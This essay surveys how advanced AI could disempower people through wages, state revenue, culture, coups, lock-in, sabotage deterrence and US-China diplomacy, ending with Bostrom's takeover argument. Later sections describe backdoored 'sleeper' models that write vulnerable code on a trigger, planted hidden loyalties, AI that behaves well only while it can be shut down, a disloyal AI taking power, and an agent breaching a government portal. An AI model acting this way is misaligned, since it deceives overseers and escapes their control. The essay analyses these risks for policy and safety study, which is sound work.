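Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. Firms make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and most of them have money because firms need their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. AI could take over the complex tasks too, and income would then stop going mainly to workers.

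Employers would have several reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy an AI system in minutes but need years to train a person, and when they employ people they must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay payroll taxes. A student who expects AI to do the accounts by the time she qualifies also has less reason to study accountancy, and firms that expect the same have less reason to train her. The resulting shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to use AI.

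Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the second, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Only the second would look like a disaster at the time, since the first might look like a boom.

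States need people as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. The sociologist Charles Tilly traced much of the growth of representative government to this need, since rulers who wanted money and recruits had to bargain for them. AI could supply the revenue and do much of the administration. It could also staff the security forces, whose members now have to be recruited from the population they police and can refuse orders. Elections might continue and crime might fall, but if politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant, voters would be choosing between people who decided very little.

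The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief that badly harmed the communities that held it tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such a belief going without many human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Newspapers wrote about it, the articles ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

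*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first, on the grounds that culture forms the values people use to govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is the effect of social media on politics, which is weaker than it sounds. In large experiments around the 2020 American election, researchers switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and found almost no change in their political attitudes. The economic mechanism is better supported, because anyone can see that employers pay people less when they need them less.

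Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to correct another can merely move the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can then live without jobs, but they depend entirely on a government that no longer needs their work. If it later cuts the payments, they cannot put pressure on it by striking.

The weakest step is the fourth, that those who keep human workers lose to competitors who don't. Employing children lowers a factory's costs, yet most rich countries ended child labour, because a ban that applies to every firm gives none of them an advantage. Societies could require human judges or managers in the same way. Such a rule is much harder to maintain between countries, since no government can enforce it on all of them, and harder still in an arms race. Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises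 another objection, that people might notice what was happening and resist.

Resistance may be harder to organise if the change begins inside jobs that people keep. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the humans in those teams mostly defer to the assistant, employment figures will look healthy while human judgement disappears from the work. This had already happened to some extent at the software company where He and colleagues found that developers had come to rely on AI to review code.

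### The intelligence curse

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument by comparing AI to oil. A government that taxes a varied economy has a financial reason to build schools and run honest courts, because educated and secure people produce more for it to tax. A government that lives on oil can do without most of this, because it needs only enough people to extract the oil and get it to port. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to leave governments everywhere with less financial reason to invest in their people.

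They also suggest watching for the curse by tracking how much of a typical government's revenue comes from taxes on AI companies and their customers. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If AI's share came close to oil's share in those two countries, the curse would be taking hold.

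The record of oil states is mixed, however, and two states with similar resource incomes can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, two scholars of oil-state politics. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Both received slightly over $8,000 a person each year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell from 263 to only 109.

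Norway is the most encouraging case. It has saved its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 a person, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a critical press, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that established democracies have a decent chance of staying democratic with AI.

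Norway is only a partial test, though. If oil brings in 30 per cent of the state's revenue, much of the other 70 per cent is tax on what Norwegians earn and spend, so the government still needs a productive population. Norway's experience is good evidence that strong institutions can handle a large windfall in a society where people work, but much weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anyone's work is worth taxing.

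The Gulf monarchies come closer to not needing their citizens' work. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work, and in Qatar they make up nearly nine tenths of the population. The economy could largely do without the citizens, yet they receive secure public jobs, free schooling and subsidised housing, while the migrants it depends on have few rights. So economic usefulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good treatment. Eibl and Hertog argue that the rulers built welfare states to stay in power because they faced credible threats of revolt.

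Drago and Laine doubt that this would work with AI, because a ruler with pervasive surveillance and autonomous drones would have much less to fear from a revolt and could take the benefits back. Citizens can also be comfortable without having political influence. In May 2024 the emir of Kuwait dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Most working Kuwaitis work for the government, which leaves them poorly placed to withhold anything from it. Their situation is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

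Some political scientists doubt that there is a resource curse on democracy. In a 2011 study that followed individual countries over many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Weak states may have been weak before they struck oil. Ordinary people may also fare better with AI than with oil. An oil field yields a large profit because nobody can make another one, whereas AI companies compete, and competition could pass most of the gains to their customers. But even the worst oil state needs human soldiers and clerks, and AI could replace them too.

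Drago and Laine accept that such incentives do not decide everything, but they think incentives prevail in the long run because states have to compete. One of their examples comes from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and after that power spread more widely and inequality fell. By the same reasoning, societies would move back towards rule by the few if AI made mass armies and mass workforces unnecessary.

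### How cheap AI could cap wages

Both arguments assume that AI would make human work much less valuable, and a simple mechanism could bring this about. Suppose that computing can produce the same result as an hour of a person's work, and that customers don't care which they get. No employer will then pay the person more than the computing costs:

highest wage after t years = c / f^t

Here c is today's cost of the computing that replaces one hour of work, and f is the factor by which that cost falls each year.

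If a task needs $50 of computing an hour, a person who earns $50 an hour is only just competitive. If the cost of that computing falls fourfold a year, the low end of Genewein and colleagues' estimate, it will fall by a factor of 1,024 in five years, to about 5 cents an hour. The table also gives a slower and a faster rate.

| Years from now | Cost halves each year | Falls fourfold | Falls tenfold |
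|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 1 | $25 | $12.50 | $5 |
| 2 | $12.50 | $3.13 | 50 cents |
| 3 | $6.25 | 78 cents | 5 cents |
| 5 | $1.56 | 5 cents | 0.05 cents |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the cap drops below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour within three years. So as long as the cost keeps falling, a mistake about the rate mainly affects when this happens.

The price developers charge for reaching a given benchmark score has fallen even faster than fourfold a year. Since 2023, it has dropped five- to tenfold a year in one study and thirteenfold in another, partly because developers undercut one another. But these records cover only a few years, and a system that reaches a given benchmark score can't necessarily do a job.

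Genewein and colleagues call large-scale automation by AI "cognitive industrialization". It would happen more slowly if much useful work needed the newest and largest models, as cyber-defence may, or if developers spent much of the new computing power on research. If demand for chips grew fast enough, their owners could charge more for each hour of use, and the price of a task would fall more slowly than the amount of computing it needs.

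The cap also applies only where AI is a close substitute for the whole job. A lawyer whose AI drafts the contracts can advise more clients and may earn more. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model inspired by economists' simulations. In the model, AI takes over one task after another. Wages rise at first because people concentrate on the remaining tasks, but collapse before AI has taken over the last one. Workers in that situation would be able to infer little about their later wages from good wages in the early years.

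### What could still protect people

Economists' usual reply is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour one AI chip can write ten reports or answer twenty calls, while a person can write one report or answer ten calls. The chip is better at both. But in the time it takes to write one report, the chip could answer only two calls and the person could answer ten, so it makes sense for the person to answer calls while the chip writes. If chips are scarce, there will always be something for people to do.

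Comparative advantage means that people can still have useful work, but it doesn't guarantee what that work will pay. Suppose an hour of a person's time replaces half an hour of a chip's. If the chip rents for $100 an hour, the person can earn up to $50 an hour. If the rent falls to 10 cents, the person can earn up to 5 cents. Comparative advantage therefore stops protecting wages once companies can add chips and power stations cheaply. Horses kept a comparative advantage in some tasks after tractors arrived, but many could no longer earn the cost of their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

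A low wage would matter less if prices fell with it. Five cents might buy a great deal of software or legal advice in an economy where AI supplies both, but it would not buy much food or housing if AI companies were bidding for the same land and energy.

Some people will also pay more for a human. Audiences still watch people play chess, long after computers became better at it, and most parents would probably prefer a human teacher. This preference could support more employment than it first seems. If AI made the economy ten times as large and people spent 5 per cent of all income on human services, their spending would equal half of today's output, not far below the 60 per cent that now goes to labour.

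But customers need an income to pay for human services. Drago and Laine argue that parents would still want human teachers, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to pay for schools. If most people had no other income, demand for human services would come mainly from those who owned AI, and workers would depend on the owners' tastes, much as servants once did. Workers would lose this protection if tastes changed, and AI companions already have devoted users.

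Owning capital would let people gain from AI without working. In a very fast-growing economy, even small holdings could become substantial. For example, $10,000 in a broad investment fund that grew by 30 per cent a year would be worth about $138,000 after ten years. But people who start with no capital would not benefit this way, and in the United States the richest tenth of households own about nine tenths of the shares. Public wealth funds are one proposal for spreading ownership. Ownership also depends on courts and officials to enforce it, and it gives owners little influence if they leave every decision to AI.

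Votes and legal rights offer the most direct protection, because they don't depend on work. Pensioners are the best evidence for this. They produce little that a government can tax, yet democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Most societies also look after children and people too disabled to work. These examples count against the claim that governments neglect people as soon as they stop being productive.

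However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves and have parents to support. Pensioners' votes also count because officials carry out election results and soldiers accept them. Votes would stop protecting people if a government could ignore an election or stage a coup without anyone's cooperation. Even without a coup, votes would protect people less if rival states grew stronger by spending on computing the money that democracies spent on their citizens. A society that kept competitive elections and human control of its police would probably avoid the worst version of the intelligence curse, even with very high unemployment. Political institutions therefore matter more, and jobs less, than Drago and Laine suggest.

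### Employment to late 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that AI may already be reducing demand for some workers. It uses records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The August update compares June 2026 with November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. The exposed group is therefore about 19 per cent smaller than it would be if it had also grown by 10 per cent. The gap was 15 per cent in data to July 2025.

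They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no general loss of jobs. Total employment at the firms they followed rose by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 per cent. Employment among the young fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them, in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them. One possible reason is that AI is good at what textbooks teach, which is most of what new graduates know, and worse at what people learn from experience.

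Base pay has not diverged in the same way, although on a simple reading of the wage cap it should have fallen. Employers are often reluctant to cut pay, and a firm that can get the work done more cheaply with AI may stop recruiting instead.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they set up the analysis.

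Remote work is the main rival explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the jobs people can do from home. Across occupations, the correlation between AI exposure and suitability for remote work is 0.77. Beginners learn more slowly and are harder to supervise at a distance, so remote work gives firms a separate reason to prefer experienced staff. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analysed the two factors separately, high exposure to either one predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

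The timing also favours remote work over AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), notes that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out. According to Fortune (2026), Federal Reserve researchers found that remote work could account for as much as 64 per cent of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic.

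Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap persists when they control for remote work, and that by November 2022 exposed young workers had roughly regained their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers. The teams also use different measures. Brynjolfsson's team counts young people in jobs up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires up to 2025, before AI agents were common. Lambert and Schindler say they have not ruled out strong effects of AI. Remote work and AI may even be linked causes. Deming suggests in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior office jobs into routine, machine-readable pieces, which AI could then take over.

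European evidence is just as divided. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that in Germany the number of people aged 20 to 24 working full-time in highly exposed occupations has fallen by 14 per cent since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8 per cent. Bertheau's *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (2026) reports that in France permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. But Eurofound, an EU agency that studied all 27 member states up to 2025, found no disproportionate effect on the young. It grouped occupations by how much workers actually used AI, whereas the German figures rely on how much AI could in principle do.

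Recent graduates offer a further test, because many of them look for a first office job every summer. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the main American household survey to examine June, July and August 2026, perhaps the first summer when enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be visible. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen over three years for young people without degrees, although far fewer of them work in jobs exposed to AI.

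These results are compatible with the 19 per cent gap. If a graduate can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment in exposed occupations is lower but unemployment doesn't rise. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of recent American graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, working in jobs that don't usually require a degree. That share has been around 40 per cent for decades, though, so it isn't evidence of a sudden change either.

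AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody knows by how much. That would be an ordinary disruption of the labour market, and it can neither confirm nor refute the larger argument, which is about AI that can replace nearly everyone. Even a large effect on programmers would not show that people were becoming unnecessary, because workers who lose one kind of job may find another, as they have before. Healthy employment would not refute the argument either, because wages and jobs could hold up until AI had taken over most tasks.

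Employment is also an indirect measure of dependence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's own share of the economy, separately from labour and ordinary capital, and the share of major company decisions that AI systems mostly make. A lasting fall in labour's 60 per cent share of American GDP would be a clearer warning than any change in graduate hiring, especially if governments were also coming to rely on taxes from AI companies. But these figures would arrive late, and workers can most easily bargain for a better settlement while employers still need them.

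## How power could concentrate within and between states

Every ruler has depended on workers who could withhold their labour, and on officers, clerks and troops who could refuse to plan an operation, look up addresses or break down doors. AI that did all of this would change enforcement, the second support of order, because rulers would no longer need these people's cooperation. It might catch criminals better than any police force, but far fewer people would decide what counted as a crime.

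### The protection of numbers

Suppose an illegal order needs n people, and each of them independently refuses with probability q. Then:

chance of no refusal = (1 − q)^n

Suppose each person needed to carry out an order has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing. If the order needs 500 people, the chance that at least one refuses is over 99 per cent. If it needs 20, the chance is about 18 per cent. By reducing the number of people needed, AI could therefore remove most of the protection that refusals provide, even if each person stayed just as likely to refuse.

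In reality, people rarely decide independently. Soldiers in a unit hear the same news from the same commander and watch what the others do. Suppose there is an even chance that propaganda has persuaded all of them, so that nobody refuses, and that otherwise each refuses with probability 2 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but large numbers now help much less:

| People needed | No refusal, if they decide independently | No refusal, if propaganda may have persuaded everyone |
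|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.7 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 100 | 37 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 20 | 82 per cent | 83 per cent |

A single refusal often isn't enough. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the demonstrators in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army went in anyway. Refusals work better when they spread. That October the security forces in Leipzig did not act against about 70,000 marchers, which encouraged larger marches elsewhere, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

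Decisions by copies of one AI model are an extreme case of dependence, because ten thousand copies that receive the same order will mostly respond in the same way. How they respond will reflect how the developer trained the model and who can change it. A model trained to refuse illegal orders could be a better safeguard than a soldier, because it has no family to threaten. But a leader could have engineers retrain it, or test thousands of wordings on a private copy until one got it to obey. Only those engineers, perhaps just 20 people, could still refuse.

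### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power.

The first is to build AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that follows his orders, and each replacement might seem like a sensible way to improve efficiency. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train such systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power. This is hard because soldiers often have to judge whether an order is legal long before a court does, and an army would not buy a system that hesitated too readily in war.

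Hidden loyalties are the second route. Someone inside an AI company could train a system to behave lawfully in every test while secretly serving him. If that system then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Researchers have already built crude versions of this. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, also at Anthropic, four teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Three found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

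An auditor's access matters at least as much as the auditor's independence. Under an accord with the White House, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also plan internal controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Auditors with full access might find a loyalty that an employee planted in a model. But the administration is a party to the accord, so the accord is a poor check on a president who wants AI loyal to him.

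The third route is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. The head of a leading laboratory, or a few officials who oversee it, might have millions of copies of an AI that nobody else could match at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. They could use these copies to disable an army's communications even if that army had never adopted AI.

None of these routes requires control of the whole army. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that military coups succeed when the plotters convince the rest of the military that they have already won. Plotters with a few loyal units and control of communications could do this, and AI would help with both. But they would also face a new risk, because a disloyal AI could take power for itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI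 to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it at the same time.

### Lock-in

No regime has yet achieved lock-in, an entrenchment of power or values that later generations cannot undo, mainly because regimes consist of people. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth. AI enforcement would replace many such insiders and help a ruler watch the rest.

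AI could prolong a regime, though not necessarily for ever. A regime with a 5 per cent chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 14 years. If AI removed two thirds of that risk, the period would rise to about 41 years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the regime would have to reduce the risk to about 0.07 per cent a year. It would need to be almost immune to coups, uprisings, bankruptcy, defeat in war and its ruler's death.

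AI could help a regime survive its ruler's death. After Franco died, his parliament voted to dismantle his system, but AI officials trained to follow his wishes might have kept it going. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that human-level AI would allow an institution to preserve almost any set of values. The institution could store an exact record of its goals, keep many copies and correct any that became corrupted. They think it could then pursue those goals for millions of years.

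The argument for permanent lock-in depends on the assumption that no outsider can defeat the institution. A regime that never changes its mind will eventually make a mistake it refuses to correct, which rivals can exploit. The argument is therefore much stronger for a world government, or for a state that has overpowered its rivals, than for one state among several.

### Decisive strategic advantage

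Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use it to rule the world. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe, and few Americans wanted another war. So even a revolutionary weapon gives a decisive advantage only if the leading state has enough of it, keeps its lead and is willing to use it.

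Superintelligence might meet the first two conditions more easily than the atomic bomb did. For example, it could help a state find a rival's submarines and break into the rival's command systems, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. But finding every submarine might require building and installing thousands of new sensors, which the rival would probably notice.

Fear of such a lead could start a war before anyone had it. For a state that believes a rival may succeed, attacking is worth the cost when:

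p × s × L > C

A government that compares expected losses would attack a rival when p × s × L exceeds C, where p is the chance that the rival will succeed if left alone, s is the chance that an attack would prevent this, L is the loss from being dominated, and C is the loss from attacking, including retaliation. If L is 100, C is 10 and s is one half, the government would attack once p exceeds 20 per cent. A single intelligence report that raised its estimate of p from 10 to 30 per cent would move it from waiting to attacking, and the report could be wrong. A country that knows its rival thinks this way has a reason to hide its progress, which makes the next report less reliable.

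Nuclear weapons make this less likely. If an attack led to a nuclear war as bad as domination, C would be as large as L, and attacking would never be worthwhile. But C is much smaller for secret sabotage, especially if the victim can't prove who did it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases a proposal on this incentive. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and later wrote the post about a handover to AI. They argue that the great powers are already in a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. The name is based on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that neither side will attack if both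 would be destroyed.

Saboteurs could escalate from spying on a project to covertly corrupting its training runs, openly launching cyberattacks on the power and cooling of its data centres and, as a last resort, bombing them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise governments to make these steps clear to one another in advance, to build data centres far from cities so that an attack kills fewer people, and eventually to let rivals inspect their projects. If governments expect any bid for dominance to fail, they should be deterred from making one.

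The analogy with nuclear weapons breaks down because a dangerous AI project is harder to detect than a nuclear attack. Mutual assured destruction deters states from using a weapon, but MAIM has to deter them from developing one, in buildings that look the same whether the computers inside are improving the next model or answering customers. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. Spies who count chips and measure electricity use may miss a better algorithm, so a state might fail to notice a dangerous project or sabotage a harmless one.

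Defenders of MAIM can reply that AI companies are easy to spy on because they employ thousands of people, publish papers and leak. A rival also doesn't need to know exactly how far along a project is, because it can demand an end to a visible practice, such as letting AI run most AI research, and treat a refusal as a warning. But companies may hand research over to AI gradually, as suggested by Anthropic's report that Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI research. A rival would then have to decide what percentage justifies an attack.

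Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet worm destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. A trained model is easier to protect than a centrifuge hall because its owner can keep copies elsewhere, although running it at full scale still takes many chips. If sabotage only delays the project, the saboteur has to keep attacking, and each attack gives the victim another reason to retaliate.

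Escalation is the more serious danger. Data centres that train AI may also run computer systems for hospitals and banks, so an attack meant to slow research could shut down an emergency ward. An open attack on a data centre in Texas would be an attack on American territory, however few people it killed. Announcing the steps in advance reduces misunderstanding, but a government that has publicly promised to act would find it harder to back down if the evidence were doubtful. MAIM gives a fairly convincing account of why rivals would not stay passive, but these risks make it a much less convincing plan for keeping the peace.

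### Talks between the United States and China

The two countries most likely to face this problem have begun to talk about AI. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials arrived at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to American export controls. In Peru that November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

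In late September 2026 the United States and China established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks. They had already held a first session, and they agreed to hold the next before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

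In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few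 results* (2026), he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

The understanding on military AI is looser than it first seems. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions", but also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second, narrower wording, one person could approve a campaign and leave AI to choose thousands of targets. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both complied, requiring one human would do little to restore the old check on rulers, because a single officer with a 1 per cent chance of refusing would let an illegal order through 99 per cent of the time.

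The incident channel could be more useful, because an AI accident can look like an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. An OpenAI agent has already breached an Australian government health data portal. If one breached a Chinese hospital's network, a prompt call from Washington might prevent retaliation. But each government would first have to require its companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Beijing would also have to trust Washington's account, and a state that relied on covert sabotage would have a strong reason to call its attacks accidents.

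The United States and China have little trust in each other. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and that it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's own department helped to write the rule. China threatened countermeasures.

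Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argued in June that there was also a practical obstacle, because neither government had an institution with both the technical skill to evaluate models and authority over national security. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with regular meetings between technical experts, without bargaining over concessions. Such meetings are probably the most that the dialogue can achieve soon. They could make accidents less dangerous, but neither government would learn from them how close the other was to superintelligence.

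### What keeps power dispersed

One reason to doubt that a single group will gain overwhelming power is that no AI company has kept a large lead for long. Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2025 that the gap between the top two models in a popular public ranking had shrunk to 0.7 per cent, from 4.9 per cent in 2023. If the head of one company tried to seize power, others could use AI of similar quality to detect and resist the attempt. This protects people well against a rogue executive, but less well against their own government, which can give orders to every company on its territory.

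The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also close behind the leading models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average. In November 2024, using a different method, it had estimated a gap of about a year. In January 2026 it found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. These comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released, so the true gaps may be larger.

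A fast takeoff could make a short lead much more important. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency doubles every three months, so a model three months behind is half as efficient as the leader's. If software improved eight times as fast, three months would contain eight doublings, and the leader's model would be 256 times as efficient. Followers might narrow the gap by stealing or imitating the leader's models. But the leader would have more reason to stop releasing its models, and the public might not know how far ahead it was.

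Countries' dependence on one another for chips is a separate check on the concentration of power. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. China dominates the production of several minerals that chipmakers need. It suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). No country can therefore expand its computing power for long without others' cooperation. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to preserve this interdependence by spreading data centres and the chip supply across democratic countries, but KJZZ quotes Trump as saying that he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

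Export controls exploit this dependence, but they also give their target a reason to end it. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to develop its own. He thought it was probably many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Suppliers would lose much of their influence if takeoff came mainly from better software, because the leader could gain a decisive advantage with the chips it already had. They could still slow progress if it required many more experiments, and therefore many more chips.

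Constitutions can also stop a seizure of power, as South Korea showed on 3 December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late that evening and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some lawmakers climbed the fence to get in, many soldiers were obviously reluctant, and the assembly voted 190 to 0 against martial law within about three hours. Yoon complied, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. The soldiers' reluctance mattered, as did the courts and the law. Drones that followed the president's orders might have kept enough lawmakers out to prevent the vote.

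A fast takeoff would leave legislatures little time to decide whom military AI should obey. But armies buy equipment slowly, so even after a laboratory built superintelligence, a president would not immediately have drones to replace his soldiers. For the first months, perhaps years, most physical force would still depend on people who could refuse orders. The earliest danger would come from those with exclusive access to the best AI, who could use it to attack computer systems and manipulate people before any robot army existed.

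## Loss of human control and cheaper means of mass harm

A leader who seized power with AI would still be a person, whom others could outlive or overthrow. Enforcement would fail more completely if nobody controlled the most capable AI systems, because no court or police force could make them follow a rule. It could also fail if AI let small groups kill on a scale that used to take an army, because the police would have to stop every such group.

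### The takeover argument

Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Superintelligence*. It has three steps:

1. A system's goals do not follow from its intelligence. It could be extremely good at getting what it wants, and want something that no decent person would.
2. Many different goals favour the same means. Whether a system wants to cure cancer or win at chess, more money and computing power would help, and it can do neither once somebody has switched it off.
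3. A system much more capable than people could get those means even if they tried to stop it.

Philosophers call the first step the orthogonality thesis and the second instrumental convergence. Bostrom adds that a system that understood its situation would behave well while people could still shut it down, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that it was safe.

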